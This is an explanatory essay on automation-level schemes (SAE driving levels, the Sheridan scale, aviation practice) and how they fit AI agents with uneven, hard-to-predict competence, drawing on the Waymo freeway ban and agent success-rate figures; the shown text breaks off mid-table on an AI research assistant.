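# Levels of automation and AI systems with uneven competence

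## What automation levels are and what uneven competence means

A scale of automation levels is an ordered list of ways to divide a task between a person and a machine. The person does everything at the lowest level, the machine does everything at the highest, and they split the task at the levels in between. Engineers drew up an early scale in the 1970s for remotely controlled machines. Scales for aircraft and cars followed, and in the 2020s researchers began to propose levels for AI systems, including agents (programs that work toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor).

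The simplest use of a level is to describe a product, so that an insurer or regulator can compare two makers' cars without examining how either is built. Designers use levels before a machine is built, because the level determines what the operator must see, how much warning a handover needs and which controls have to stay within reach. People also use levels to decide on oversight, meaning the monitoring, approval, correction or later review of a system's work by a person or another system. A person who has to watch the machine needs training and time to react. If nobody watches, the machine needs a fallback, which is an arrangement for what happens, and who acts, when it fails. One step on the driving scale, for example, marks the point at which the person behind the wheel may stop watching the road, so who should have been paying attention before a crash depends on whether the car had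 reached that step.

### Division of work, capability and permission

An automation level can describe how work is divided between people and the system, what the system is able to do, or what it is permitted to do without a person's involvement, whatever its capability. People who argue about levels do not always mean the same thing.

*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) describes an episode at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Claude did the technical work and the engineer made the decision. Claude could probably have deployed the fix too, since deploying a tested repair is usually a smaller job than finding the fault, so it presumably stopped because it lacked permission. The division of work alone doesn't show whether an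 agent has reached the limit of its ability or the limit of its authority, and the two cases need quite different supervision.

The distinction also matters for reading companies' figures. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work after only general instructions, while people supervise. The two companies' percentages can't be used to rank them, because Anthropic's measures how work is divided, while OpenAI's estimates how often its agents succeed at a task with nobody stepping in, which is closer to capability.

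Capability and permission can move in opposite directions, so a single scale that combines them cannot show both changes. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and responded by confining Astra to research environments with higher security. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that computing power for experiments on models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week.

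### The two parts of uneven competence

A system has uneven competence when it does well on some tasks but fails on others that look similar, and its users cannot easily predict which. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) calls this variation "local heterogeneity" and users' inability to see it "opacity". He argues that what matters to a user is local reliability, meaning how likely the system is to be right on the task at hand, but users typically see only averages.

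Neither part does much harm alone. A pocket calculator is very good at arithmetic and useless at translation, but this causes no confusion because everyone knows what it can do. A machine that failed at random on a tenth of tasks of every kind would be unpredictable, but its owner could check all its work equally. When both parts are present, some tasks need a lot of checking and others hardly any, and the user does not know which. Gans points out that such users delegate tasks the system does unreliably and do themselves the tasks it does reliably.

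Uneven competence is usually called "jagged". In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had also led self-driving technology at Tesla, wrote of "jagged intelligence", in which some things work extremely well, others fail catastrophically, and "it's not always obvious which is which" (quoted in Metz, 2026, *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*). Dell'Acqua and colleagues had already described a "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 paper on management consultants, which probably inspired Karpathy, according to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the word's history.

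A model's competence can be uneven even within a single software task. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practicing three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models could write hundreds of valid lines of code for a board with draggable pieces, but they could not reliably complete the task from a single prompt. The most frequent fault was an impossible position, such as one with White to play and Black already in check. A novice programmer might struggle with the dragging but would at least check that the page worked. Mineault and his coauthors expect later models to fix this particular fault, but the more general problem for users is that they can't tell from a polished board whether the positions on it are valid.

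Sometimes a small change to a problem is enough to make AI systems perform worse. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recounts that researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to arithmetic word problems, such as that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were a bit smaller than average. The remarks didn't change the arithmetic, but the researchers found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse than on the plain versions.

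People are uneven too, of course. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore measure a model's unevenness against a human baseline. For each task $i$ they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They cap each result at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score does not swamp the rest. Their jaggedness index is the spread of these capped scores over $N$ tasks:

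$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

A model that beats people by the same margin at everything scores 0, as does one that is equally worse at everything. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro comes out 1.99 standard deviations above human experts on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, which gives $J = 1.50$. For its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, the scores are 2.29 and 0.47, and $J$ falls to 0.91. (With only two tasks, $J$ is just half the distance between the two scores, so the numbers illustrate the method and little more.)

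The index measures variation but not opacity, so a lower $J$ helps a user very little if the remaining weak spots are as hard to see as before. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's measured profile with the profile its users perceive. They warn that people who see what a model does best may overestimate how well it does at its worst, and trust it too much. That inference is much less safe for these systems than for people, for whom it works tolerably well. Someone who can solve olympiad problems, for example, can nearly always count the chairs in a room.

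### One company's agents on two kinds of work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimates how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks without human help between August 1 and October 18. The estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, and 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model and serves its answers to users, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An agent given equal numbers of both jobs would average 52%, which is 27 percentage points away from its rate on either one.

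OpenAI's 25% counts only tasks that agents completed successfully without intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, turned it into a failure rate of 75%, but the remainder may include tasks that agents finished after a person stepped in. Such help is common. In its September account, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention.

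The rates are also rising. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents over those months. Better agents would produce such a rise, but so would better selective delegation, which means giving a system only the tasks it is likely to do reliably, and the two explanations can't be separated using these figures. If delegation explains much of the gain, then OpenAI's researchers have been learning where the weak spots are, and the opacity can be partly overcome.

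The figures show variation more clearly than opacity. A researcher who knows that serving code is a weak area can watch it more closely. But about one attempt in four there succeeds unaided, and the researcher can't tell from the percentage which ones will.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, concludes that performance varies so widely among tasks and contexts that it is difficult to assess general-purpose AI "with a single metric". It cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better in controlled tests than in real use and results depend heavily on the examples and prompt the tester chooses.

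The length of task a system can handle is a sensible single metric, but it depends on the reliability required. When the safety report appeared in February, the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours, but reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. By August, Mineault and colleagues cited a length of 16 hours at 50% reliability for Anthropic's Mythos, 240 times the figure for GPT-4. Tasks at 80% reliability were still only about a fifth as long as tasks at 50%.

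Ratings also go out of date. Bengio and his coauthors wrote that general-purpose AI could not solve mathematical problems that require novel insight. But in October, OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, according to The Rundown AI.

### A single label for an uneven system

All this makes trouble for levels, because a level is a single label and the reliability of these systems varies from task to task. Suppose a laboratory puts its coding agents at a level where the agent works alone and a person reviews the results afterwards. That may be reasonable for monitoring training runs, and it is rash for serving code. A stricter level, with a person checking every step, would suit the serving code and waste much of the agents' usefulness on monitoring. The laboratory could give each kind of work its own level, which would certainly help, but the variation continues inside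 each kind. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, gave 30 model variants 155 open-ended scientific questions and counted the distinct, coherent ideas each produced. The stronger models had higher averages and also a much wider spread, with bursts of ideas on some questions and very few on others. (Some widening is to be expected in any count without a ceiling, and a count of ideas is only a rough stand-in for reliability.)

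There are five main views on what to do about this:

- The driving levels of SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, tie a feature's level to its operating domain, the stated conditions in which its maker designed it to work.
- Thomas Sheridan's scale for remote-controlled machines led to schemes in aviation that set a separate level for each function, so that a machine may gather information at a high level and make decisions at a low one.
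- The Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence), from researchers at Google DeepMind, rate capability by the standard a system reaches on most of a wide range of tasks.
- Autonomy levels for AI agents set permission, and treat it as a choice that designers can make separately from capability.
- Some critics would give up levels altogether and work out, for each activity, how the person and the machine depend on each other.

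These views differ on whether anyone can know the limits of a system's competence before giving it a task, and on whether people can do the supervising that a level assigns to them. A scheme that confines a machine to the conditions in which it works depends on knowing those limits in advance. Mineault and colleagues note that people can find the boundary hard to predict, though programs that forecast the success of other programs have improved notably. Permission levels depend heavily on supervision, because requiring a person to approve each action protects people only if that person checks the action. Someone who has just seen an agent get a long run of tasks right has little reason to check the next one carefully.

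## The driving levels: who drives, and within what limits

SAE International published its levels of driving automation in January 2014, in a document known as J3016. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), though work on a successor has begun. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which moved to the "to be revised" stage in June 2023. DIN, the German standards body, lists August 2023 as the start of the revision project.

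### The driving task and the six levels

The levels divide up the "dynamic driving task", which is the moment-to-moment work of operating a car in traffic and doesn't include choosing the destination. The driver steers, controls the speed, and watches the road and responds to what happens there. This last part, which engineers call object and event detection and response, is the hard part to automate. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, told an SAE International magazine in 2021 that engineers could manage steering and speed but could not yet automate detection and response completely.

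If the automation fails or the car leaves its operating domain, a person or the system has to perform the fallback, either by taking over the driving or bringing the car to a safe stop. A safely stopped car, such as one on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights flashing, is in a "minimal risk condition".

The standard's term for the operating domain is "operational design domain" (ODD). The web page *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighborhood in good weather.

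A consortium of six carmakers turned these terms into a flow chart for assigning a level. Tellis, in *CAMP Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, presents it as five questions about a feature:

1. Does it control steering or speed on a sustained basis? If not, it is Level 0 (no driving automation).
2. Does it control both? If not, it is Level 1 (driver assistance).
3. Does the driver have to supervise it in normal operation? If so, it is Level 2 (partial driving automation).
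4. Does it rely on the driver to take over when it isn't working normally? If so, it is Level 3 (conditional driving automation).
5. Does it work only in some conditions? If so, it is Level 4 (high driving automation). If it works wherever a person could drive, it is Level 5 (full driving automation).

Emergency braking and similar systems don't count toward a level, because they step in only for a moment.

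Tellis illustrates the difference between the middle levels with a feature for traffic jams. The car is crawling along a straight road when debris falls from a truck ahead, which the feature was not designed to handle. At Level 2, the car does not have to detect the debris, because the driver is supposed to be watching. At Level 3, the car must detect that it is reaching the edge of its operating domain, early enough for a driver who has been doing something else to look up and take control. At Level 4, the car has to find a safe place to stop by itself, and it should keep control while a handover would be dangerous.

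Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the car can be relied on to handle the fallback without a person. Wendling points out that a Level 3 car may sometimes pull over unaided when it detects a fault. But it can't always do so, for instance on a bridge without a shoulder, so a person has to stay ready to drive.

An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society finds a circularity in the 2021 text, under which the minimal risk condition varies with the type of failure and the conditions at the time. If that condition is simply the best state the system can still reach, a car that can only stop in its own lane reaches it whenever it stops there. That makes the car Level 4, and no feature that reliably stops is left at Level 3. The essay proposes a fixed expectation that the car must stop outside the traffic lanes unless a mechanical fault or the road itself prevents it. A broken driveshaft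 would excuse stopping in the lane, but a car that lost its sensors when it hit a deer, and stopped in its lane because it couldn't tell whether the way to the shoulder was clear, would have failed, even if it did the best it could. This seems a clear improvement, since a Level 4 claim is worth little if no outcome could disprove it.

### Features and design intent

A level describes a driving feature rather than a whole car, so "a Level 4 car" is shorthand at best. The sample definitions in ISO/SAE include a Level 3 feature that drives in heavy traffic on freeways and a Level 4 feature that drives within a mapped city center, and one driving system can have several features at different levels. A person might drive to the freeway, hand over to a Level 3 feature, take the wheel again at the exit and leave the parking to a Level 4 valet feature.

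The level also depends on what the maker designed each party to do, regardless of what they actually do. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that keeps a set distance from the car in front. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

A feature is likewise Level 4 if its maker designed it to do all the driving and the fallback within its domain, even if it does them badly. A buyer can't learn from the level how often the feature crashes, or whether it drives better than a Level 2 feature with an attentive person at the wheel. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society essay accepts that a failure doesn't necessarily mean the developer chose the wrong level. But it calls for the next edition to separate a feature's "aspirational" level from its "functional" one, a difference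 it considers legally significant.

A car's level can depend on what its remote operator does, even when the car takes the same path. Wendling describes a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in the operations center steers it around with a joystick, it is a Level 3 vehicle. If that person only sends instructions and the car carries out the maneuver, it is Level 4.

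### Why tie a level to a domain?

Defining a level within stated limits is attractive for a machine with uneven competence, because the claim is conditional and doesn't require averaging over strong and weak tasks. A robotaxi's maker can state that the car does all the driving in a certain city in certain weather, and keep it off snowy mountain passes. The maker doesn't have to work out how the car's skill on dry city streets should offset its helplessness on those passes. The car's weakness in snow does no harm as long as the car stays within the limits.

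*Driving Automation Definitions* describes the level and the operating domain together as the developer's promise to the public. Such a promise is much easier to check than a claim about overall ability, because a regulator can look at what happened inside the stated conditions. If the developer breaks it, the regulator can withdraw part of the domain and leave the rest.

These limits work only if the domain can be described beforehand and someone or something notices when the car is about to leave it. Both are fairly easy for conditions that don't change. A car can compare its position with a map and keep a freeway feature from starting on a side street. But it can't look up fallen debris, a sudden storm or a flagman in the road. It has to perceive them, so if its perception fails, it may not detect that it has reached its limit.

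The carmakers' consortium saw this difficulty early. According to Tellis, its principles required a Level 3 feature to detect that it was leaving its domain in time to alert the driver, and a Level 4 feature to check continuously that it was still inside its domain. The consortium also concluded that a way to regain the attention of a driver who had stopped watching "requires invention". It drew up preliminary tests only for Level 2 because it found that the possible tests for Level 3 and above were "virtually unlimited" and depended on each design.

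### Koopman's criticism of Levels 2 and 3

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, thinks the levels are weakest where a person has to compensate for what the automation can't do. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) and a 2022 post, he argues that drivers who no longer have to steer stop paying attention, and that the problem gets worse as the automation gets better. He supports the second claim with a conceptual graph rather than data. Experiments on drivers taking back control test it more directly.

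He also argues that supervising a car is a different job from driving one, and that being good at driving does not make someone good at supervising. A driver who sees a fire truck stopped ahead brakes, while a supervisor has to guess whether the car has detected it and how long it is safe to wait and find out. In a left turn across traffic, the supervisor may learn that the car has misjudged the gap only after it has started to move.

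Koopman also objects that J3016 does not require a Level 2 feature to switch itself off outside its operating domain. A feature designed for divided highways without cross traffic can therefore stay available on other roads. Some companies enforce the limit, and others leave it to the driver. If nobody enforces it, the limit exists only in the manual, and the argument that the claim is safely confined fails. This is one reason he thinks no government should write the SAE levels into its safety regulations.

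Koopman proposes defining "Level 2+", a label that marketers already use but the standard rules out. It would cover any Level 2 feature that can also turn at an intersection or take an interchange, and regulators would treat it like Level 3. The car would then have to keep itself safe while the driver re-engaged with driving, which he thinks could take 10 or 30 seconds and sometimes longer.

Koopman thinks Level 3 works only if the system can tell with almost complete reliability when the driver needs to step in. He says this is part of the hardest problem in the field, "having the automation know when it doesn't know what to do". A system that has learned from examples is bad at handling unfamiliar things, but at Level 3 it must at least recognize that they are unfamiliar. He is more hopeful about the narrow case allowed by European rules, in which a car drives itself in slow freeway jams.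 At that speed it can stop before it hits most things, so it doesn't have to recognize all of them. Even there, he warns against assuming there will be no pedestrians, since a crash may have caused the jam and dazed people may be walking between the cars.

Wendling rejects the idea of a Level 2+, saying there are "no in-betweens". Either the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road or they don't. In her view, a feature that does all the driving "except sometimes it screws up" is Level 2, however impressive it is, because the person has to keep watching. General Motors' Super Cruise is an example. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel, but the system doesn't guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so it uses a camera to make sure they are looking at the road.

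This reply is right about what the levels classify, but it doesn't address Koopman's main worry. The levels assign the same role to the driver of a basic lane-centering car and the driver of a car that handles city intersections, with no way to record that the second driver's job is much harder in practice.

Wendling and Koopman agree more about Level 3 than their tone suggests. Wendling says that the car must deal with every urgent situation itself before it hands over, because giving control to an unprepared person in an emergency "doesn't make sense", and she notes that Germany has put this into law. Koopman asks for nearly the same thing, but they disagree about whether a document of definitions should demand it. Wendling describes J3016 as a convention that could have been different but is complete and consistent, and adds that its critics couldn't have these arguments without its vocabulary.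 The Stanford Center for Internet and Society essay defends Level 3 in a similar way. It argues that some carmakers are building such features, and that deleting the term because it is controversial would be like deleting a controversial word from the dictionary.

### How people read the numbers

The 2021 text describes the levels as "nominal rather than ordinal", meaning that they name different arrangements without ranking them. People still rank them, and in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) blame the numbering, which leads readers to treat each level as more advanced than the one below. They also object that a single number combines what the system can do, and where it can do it, with what the person has to do.

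Harms and colleagues found in 2021 that 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car had yet reached the European market. This doesn't show that the levels caused the mistake, and product names are at least as likely a cause. Kim and her coauthors mention a 2019 count in which four of ten commercial vehicles had the word "pilot" in the name of a Level 2 function. They also mention research in which names with "auto" instead of "assist" made drivers feel less responsible for driving safely.

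Kim and colleagues held a three-hour workshop with seven European experts on how buyers, carmakers and policymakers use the levels, and also read advertisements, news items and owner's manuals. They did not survey the public. Perhaps most usefully, they found that the manuals for well-known Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPilot Assist, used the makers' own product names and left out the SAE levels. So a buyer may hear "Level 2" in the showroom and find no mention of it in the manual that explains when to watch the road.

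Specialists can confuse the terms too. Kim and colleagues list lane keeping assistance as a Level 1 feature, but SAE International counts it among the momentary systems that fall outside the levels. Kim and colleagues seem to mean a system that steers continuously to keep the car centered, which would qualify as Level 1.

Wendling defends J3016 as an engineering standard that is "not really aimed at the general public", and says a simplified public version has drawn few complaints. Kim and colleagues accept that it was written for experts but point out that journalists, car buyers and lawmakers now read it too. They would keep a detailed scheme for engineers, with separate entries for the system's capability and the person's role, and give the public a few unnumbered modes: manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. Others would drop the levels entirely.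 Kim and colleagues concede that nobody has yet produced a clearly better taxonomy. With their proposed modes, drivers could at least learn from the name whether to keep watching, which is what they most need to know.

### Waymo and the California freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the best test of the scheme on real roads. Its driverless service is Level 4 under the standard. Nobody sits in the driver's seat, so no one on board can make up for a mistake about where the operating domain ends.

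Waymo's cars have a very good average safety record. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's September analysis, which found 841 fewer injury crashes than the company would expect from human drivers. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles and adds that the advantage was larger for pedestrians and cyclists. Together, the figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles compared with 3.8.

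TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a similar result from an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund. The robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The two percentages come from different counts of crashes and different distances, so they can differ without either being wrong.

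Waymo's cars still handled highway work zones poorly. On May 18, 2026, they drove into active construction zones on California freeways. The company paused its freeway rides and filed a federal recall report in June. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year.

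On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson cites an "imminent hazard to public safety" and notes that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

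Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in the other states where it offered them, but kept serving city streets. Potter reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and that the closure on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Freeway closures must make up a tiny part of 271 million miles, so the cars could handle them badly and still have a good average.

Narrowing the domain after such a failure vindicates the scheme in one way, because the DMV did not have to decide whether Waymo's cars drive well overall, which they evidently do. It could bar the cars from freeways, leave them on the streets, and require proof that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they could return to freeways. The cars remained Level 4, and only their operating domain changed. If the regulator had only an overall grade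 to go on, it would have had to choose between banning a service that seems to prevent many injuries and tolerating cars in work zones.

But the new boundary is much broader than the weakness. The cars failed at closures and at a police traffic break, while the order covers every freeway mile, most of which have neither at any given time. The DMV could hardly have drawn a narrower boundary. Software can tell a freeway from a street using a map, but a map won't show that police started holding back traffic two minutes ago. Published roadwork schedules help with planned closures, if crews keep to them. To keep the cars out of closures only, Waymo would need cars that recognize closures, which is the ability they lacked.

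Waymo's cars violated the carmakers' principles for Level 4 whether or not Waymo counted work zones as part of its operating domain. The cars either drove badly inside the domain or failed to notice that they were leaving it.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how Waymo expands in steps, from closed-course trials to phased testing on public roads. Yet no one identified the weakness until cars drove into closures, and it recurred after the first round of corrections. The operating domain worked well for containing a known failure but poorly for predicting one. That may be acceptable for robotaxis, because the failures are visible, the order came within a week, and workers on Route 101 were lucky enough to escape harm. It is much less acceptable where a first failure could be disastrous or go unnoticed for months.

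Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Because a feature's level depends on its design intent, the feature being tested can keep its Level 4 label even though a person is watching the road, as at Level 2. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society essay argues that the standard should recognize this difference between aspirational and functional levels.

### An operating domain for an AI agent

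A laboratory could write an operating domain for a coding agent. It might allow the agent to work only in certain folders and programming languages, on tasks that would take a person less than four hours, with no access to the systems that customers use. Ordinary software could enforce most of these conditions, much as a map keeps a robotaxi inside its city. They would limit the damage the agent could do. But keeping it away from customers' systems only restricts what it is permitted to do, and it can be just as wrong inside its allowed folders as outside them.

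It is harder to write conditions that separate the tasks an agent will do well from those it will do badly. Sorting tasks by kind of work helps only partly. OpenAI could have excluded the code that serves finished models and allowed the monitoring of training runs, where its agents did far better. But the agents would still have no unaided success on about one monitoring task in five, and the category doesn't show which tasks those are. A driving feature that needed a human to take over on every fifth trip inside its domain could not run without a driver. The driving levels allow any amount of unevenness outside the domain, but they require high and fairly steady reliability inside it.

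Some failures of language models can't be excluded by written conditions. For example, irrelevant remarks in the Apple researchers' arithmetic problems led models to wrong answers. To limit a model to a domain of "word problems without irrelevant remarks", someone has to know which remarks are irrelevant, and that takes most of the understanding needed to solve the problem. By contrast, someone can check for road conditions such as rain, darkness or a speed above 40 miles an hour without driving the car.

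An agent may also leave its domain without crossing a visible boundary. A request to repair a failing test can lead to a change in the billing system through a series of steps that are each sensible. If only the model doing the work judges whether it is still within its domain, a model that misunderstands the task will probably misjudge the boundary too. This is the same as Koopman's problem with Level 3, except that a car has more outside signals to rely on, such as maps and weather reports.

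Defining an agent's domain by how people can check the results may be more promising. In the chess exercise that Mineault and his coauthors gave to three models, nobody could have listed in advance the prompts that would produce an impossible position, but a short program can tell whether a position is legal and reject the page if it isn't. A laboratory can define the domain as "tasks whose results a program can test" without a theory of where the model fails. This domain covers only part of what people want agents to do, and a test catches only the faults that its author thought of. For example, a checker for legal positions would pass a legal position that has no winning move.

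Agents have one advantage over cars, which is that their fallback usually does little harm. A car that stops in a freeway lane because it is unsure creates a new danger. A coding agent that is unsure can normally stop, leave the files as they were and wait for a person, unless it is halfway through something like moving a database. A needless stop wastes a few minutes of someone's time, so developers can have an agent stop on much weaker evidence of trouble than would justify stopping a car in traffic.

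## The Sheridan scale and aviation: a level for each function

Aviation researchers set a separate level of automation for each of a machine's functions, whereas the driving levels give each feature one number. Separate levels were meant to let a system do a lot on its own where it is strong and very little where it is weak.

The Sheridan scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how a human operator and a computer could share control of a remote underwater vehicle's arms and sensors. Engineers at the time could not build a robot that would do one-off jobs on the seabed unaided. It was more practical to add some computer help to a remote-controlled vehicle and leave planning and decisions to the operator, so the useful part of the scale was the steps between manual and automatic control.

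The version that most people quote comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase, the ten levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
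6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts without asking and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything, acts on its own and ignores the person.

The steps between levels change different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers, and Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what it tells the person afterwards. If the person doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at Level 5 but goes ahead at Level 6. A coding agent that asks before deleting a folder is at Level 5, and one that announces it will delete the folder in thirty seconds unless stopped is at Level 6. For the folder's owner, that is a much bigger step than the one from Level 2 to Level 3.

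Sheridan and Verplank's original table described a single decision. For each level, it listed what the person does and what the computer does: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party. The short form keeps only one line per level, so readers can no longer see that each level combines smaller assignments that a designer could combine differently. For instance, a person could find the options and the computer could choose among them, but no level describes that arrangement. Some of the wording also changed. In the original Level 6, the computer gives notice in plenty of time for the person to stop it, while the later version allows only a restricted time. The short form also omits the reminder that the scale is about one decision, so people apply it to whole systems that make thousands of decisions of different kinds.

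### Four stages

The ten levels mostly describe deciding and acting, and say little about finding things out. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a system's functions into four stages, modeled on the way people process information:

- Information acquisition is sensing and recording, as when a radar tracks aircraft.
- Information analysis is drawing inferences, such as predicting where an aircraft will be in five minutes.
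- Decision selection is choosing among possible actions.
- Action implementation is carrying out the choice. A photocopier, for example, can leave the sorting and stapling to its user or do both itself.

Each stage has its own level, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. If every stage had ten steps, a system's automation would be a profile of four numbers:

$$A = (a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4)$$

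Many profiles can't be ranked against each other, because system $A$ is clearly at least as automated as system $B$ only if $a_i \ge b_i$ at every stage. For example, machines with the profiles (8, 8, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 8, 8) both average 5 but need very different supervision. The first gathers and analyzes nearly everything and leaves the decision to a person. The second relies on a person for its facts, then decides and acts on its own.

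The model includes a procedure for choosing the levels. A designer picks the stages to automate, gives each a provisional level, and judges how well a person would perform in that arrangement by considering their mental workload, situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on), complacency (failing to check a machine that is usually right) and loss of skills through disuse. If the arrangement does badly on these criteria, the designer changes the levels and tries again. The designer then considers secondary criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do, and may have to start over as a result.

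Human performance is considered before reliability because automation changes people's work as well as reducing it, and can also give them the new task of coordinating with the machine. This order made more sense in 2000 than it does for a language model. Engineers could test an alarm, measure its failure rate and then decide whether that rate was good enough. When reliability varies from case to case, it affects the human criteria from the start. A person's workload depends on how many outputs need checking, and complacency does more harm when people miss a bad output in a long run of good ones.

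### The airlines' experience

According to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), several airlines began with policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple, rigid hierarchy. After training and flying with these definitions, several of them concluded that they had assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) co-chaired the group with a pilots' union and an airline association.

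An airliner has an autopilot, which moves the controls; a flight director, which shows the pilot where to steer; an autothrottle, which sets engine power; and a flight management system, which stores the route. Pilots can turn each on or off independently, which gives up to 16 combinations. For example, they may follow the flight director by hand while the autothrottle sets the power, or use the autopilot and set the power themselves. There is no sensible way to say whether using the autopilot without the autothrottle is a higher level of automation than the reverse.

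The airlines that had tried levels rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. The group also had doubts about a rule at some airlines that pilots should turn off all the automation when they are confused, because in some aircraft it might be better to disengage the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on.

This evidence comes mainly from interviews, and the group does not say how many airlines it means by "several". Still, these airlines gave up using one level for the whole cockpit, even though a simple ladder would have been easier to teach. The evidence doesn't show whether a level for each function would have served them better. Cockpit features don't match the four stages neatly either. An autothrottle senses the speed, works out the power needed and sets it, so it covers all four stages for one narrow task.

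The FAA's advisory committee on airline training (ACT ARC) later took up the finding in *Recommendation 16-10* and criticized policies that specified levels instead of treating automation as a tool for managing the flight path. The FAA took a similar position in *Flightpath Management* (2022), and its recommended practices for airlines remain in force.

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) is based on the principle that designers automate specific tasks, not the aircraft. It proposes four categories of automation for a task. Assistive automation helps the pilot but can't perform the task alone. Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and is ready to take over. Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it runs, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot performs the task when it doesn't. With autonomous automation, the pilot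 has no means of performing the task, so the automation must respond appropriately in every possible operating condition.

These categories rightly require more of the machine as the pilot becomes less able to make up for its failures. A system with uneven competence could be assistive or supervised. It could be alternative if someone or something could tell when it was about to fail, but it could hardly be autonomous. More precise categories also give one person more to keep in mind, and the FAA warns that pilots have to understand all the automated tasks together and that the combined complexity can become a significant risk.

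### Levels for an AI research assistant

The four stages transfer easily to an AI research assistant. Suppose a medical team uses one to review 200 published trials of a sleeping pill and find out whether it makes older patients more likely to fall. The team might set these levels:

| Stage | What the assistant does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Searches the databases, downloads papers and keeps a log that the team can read | High (about 8) |
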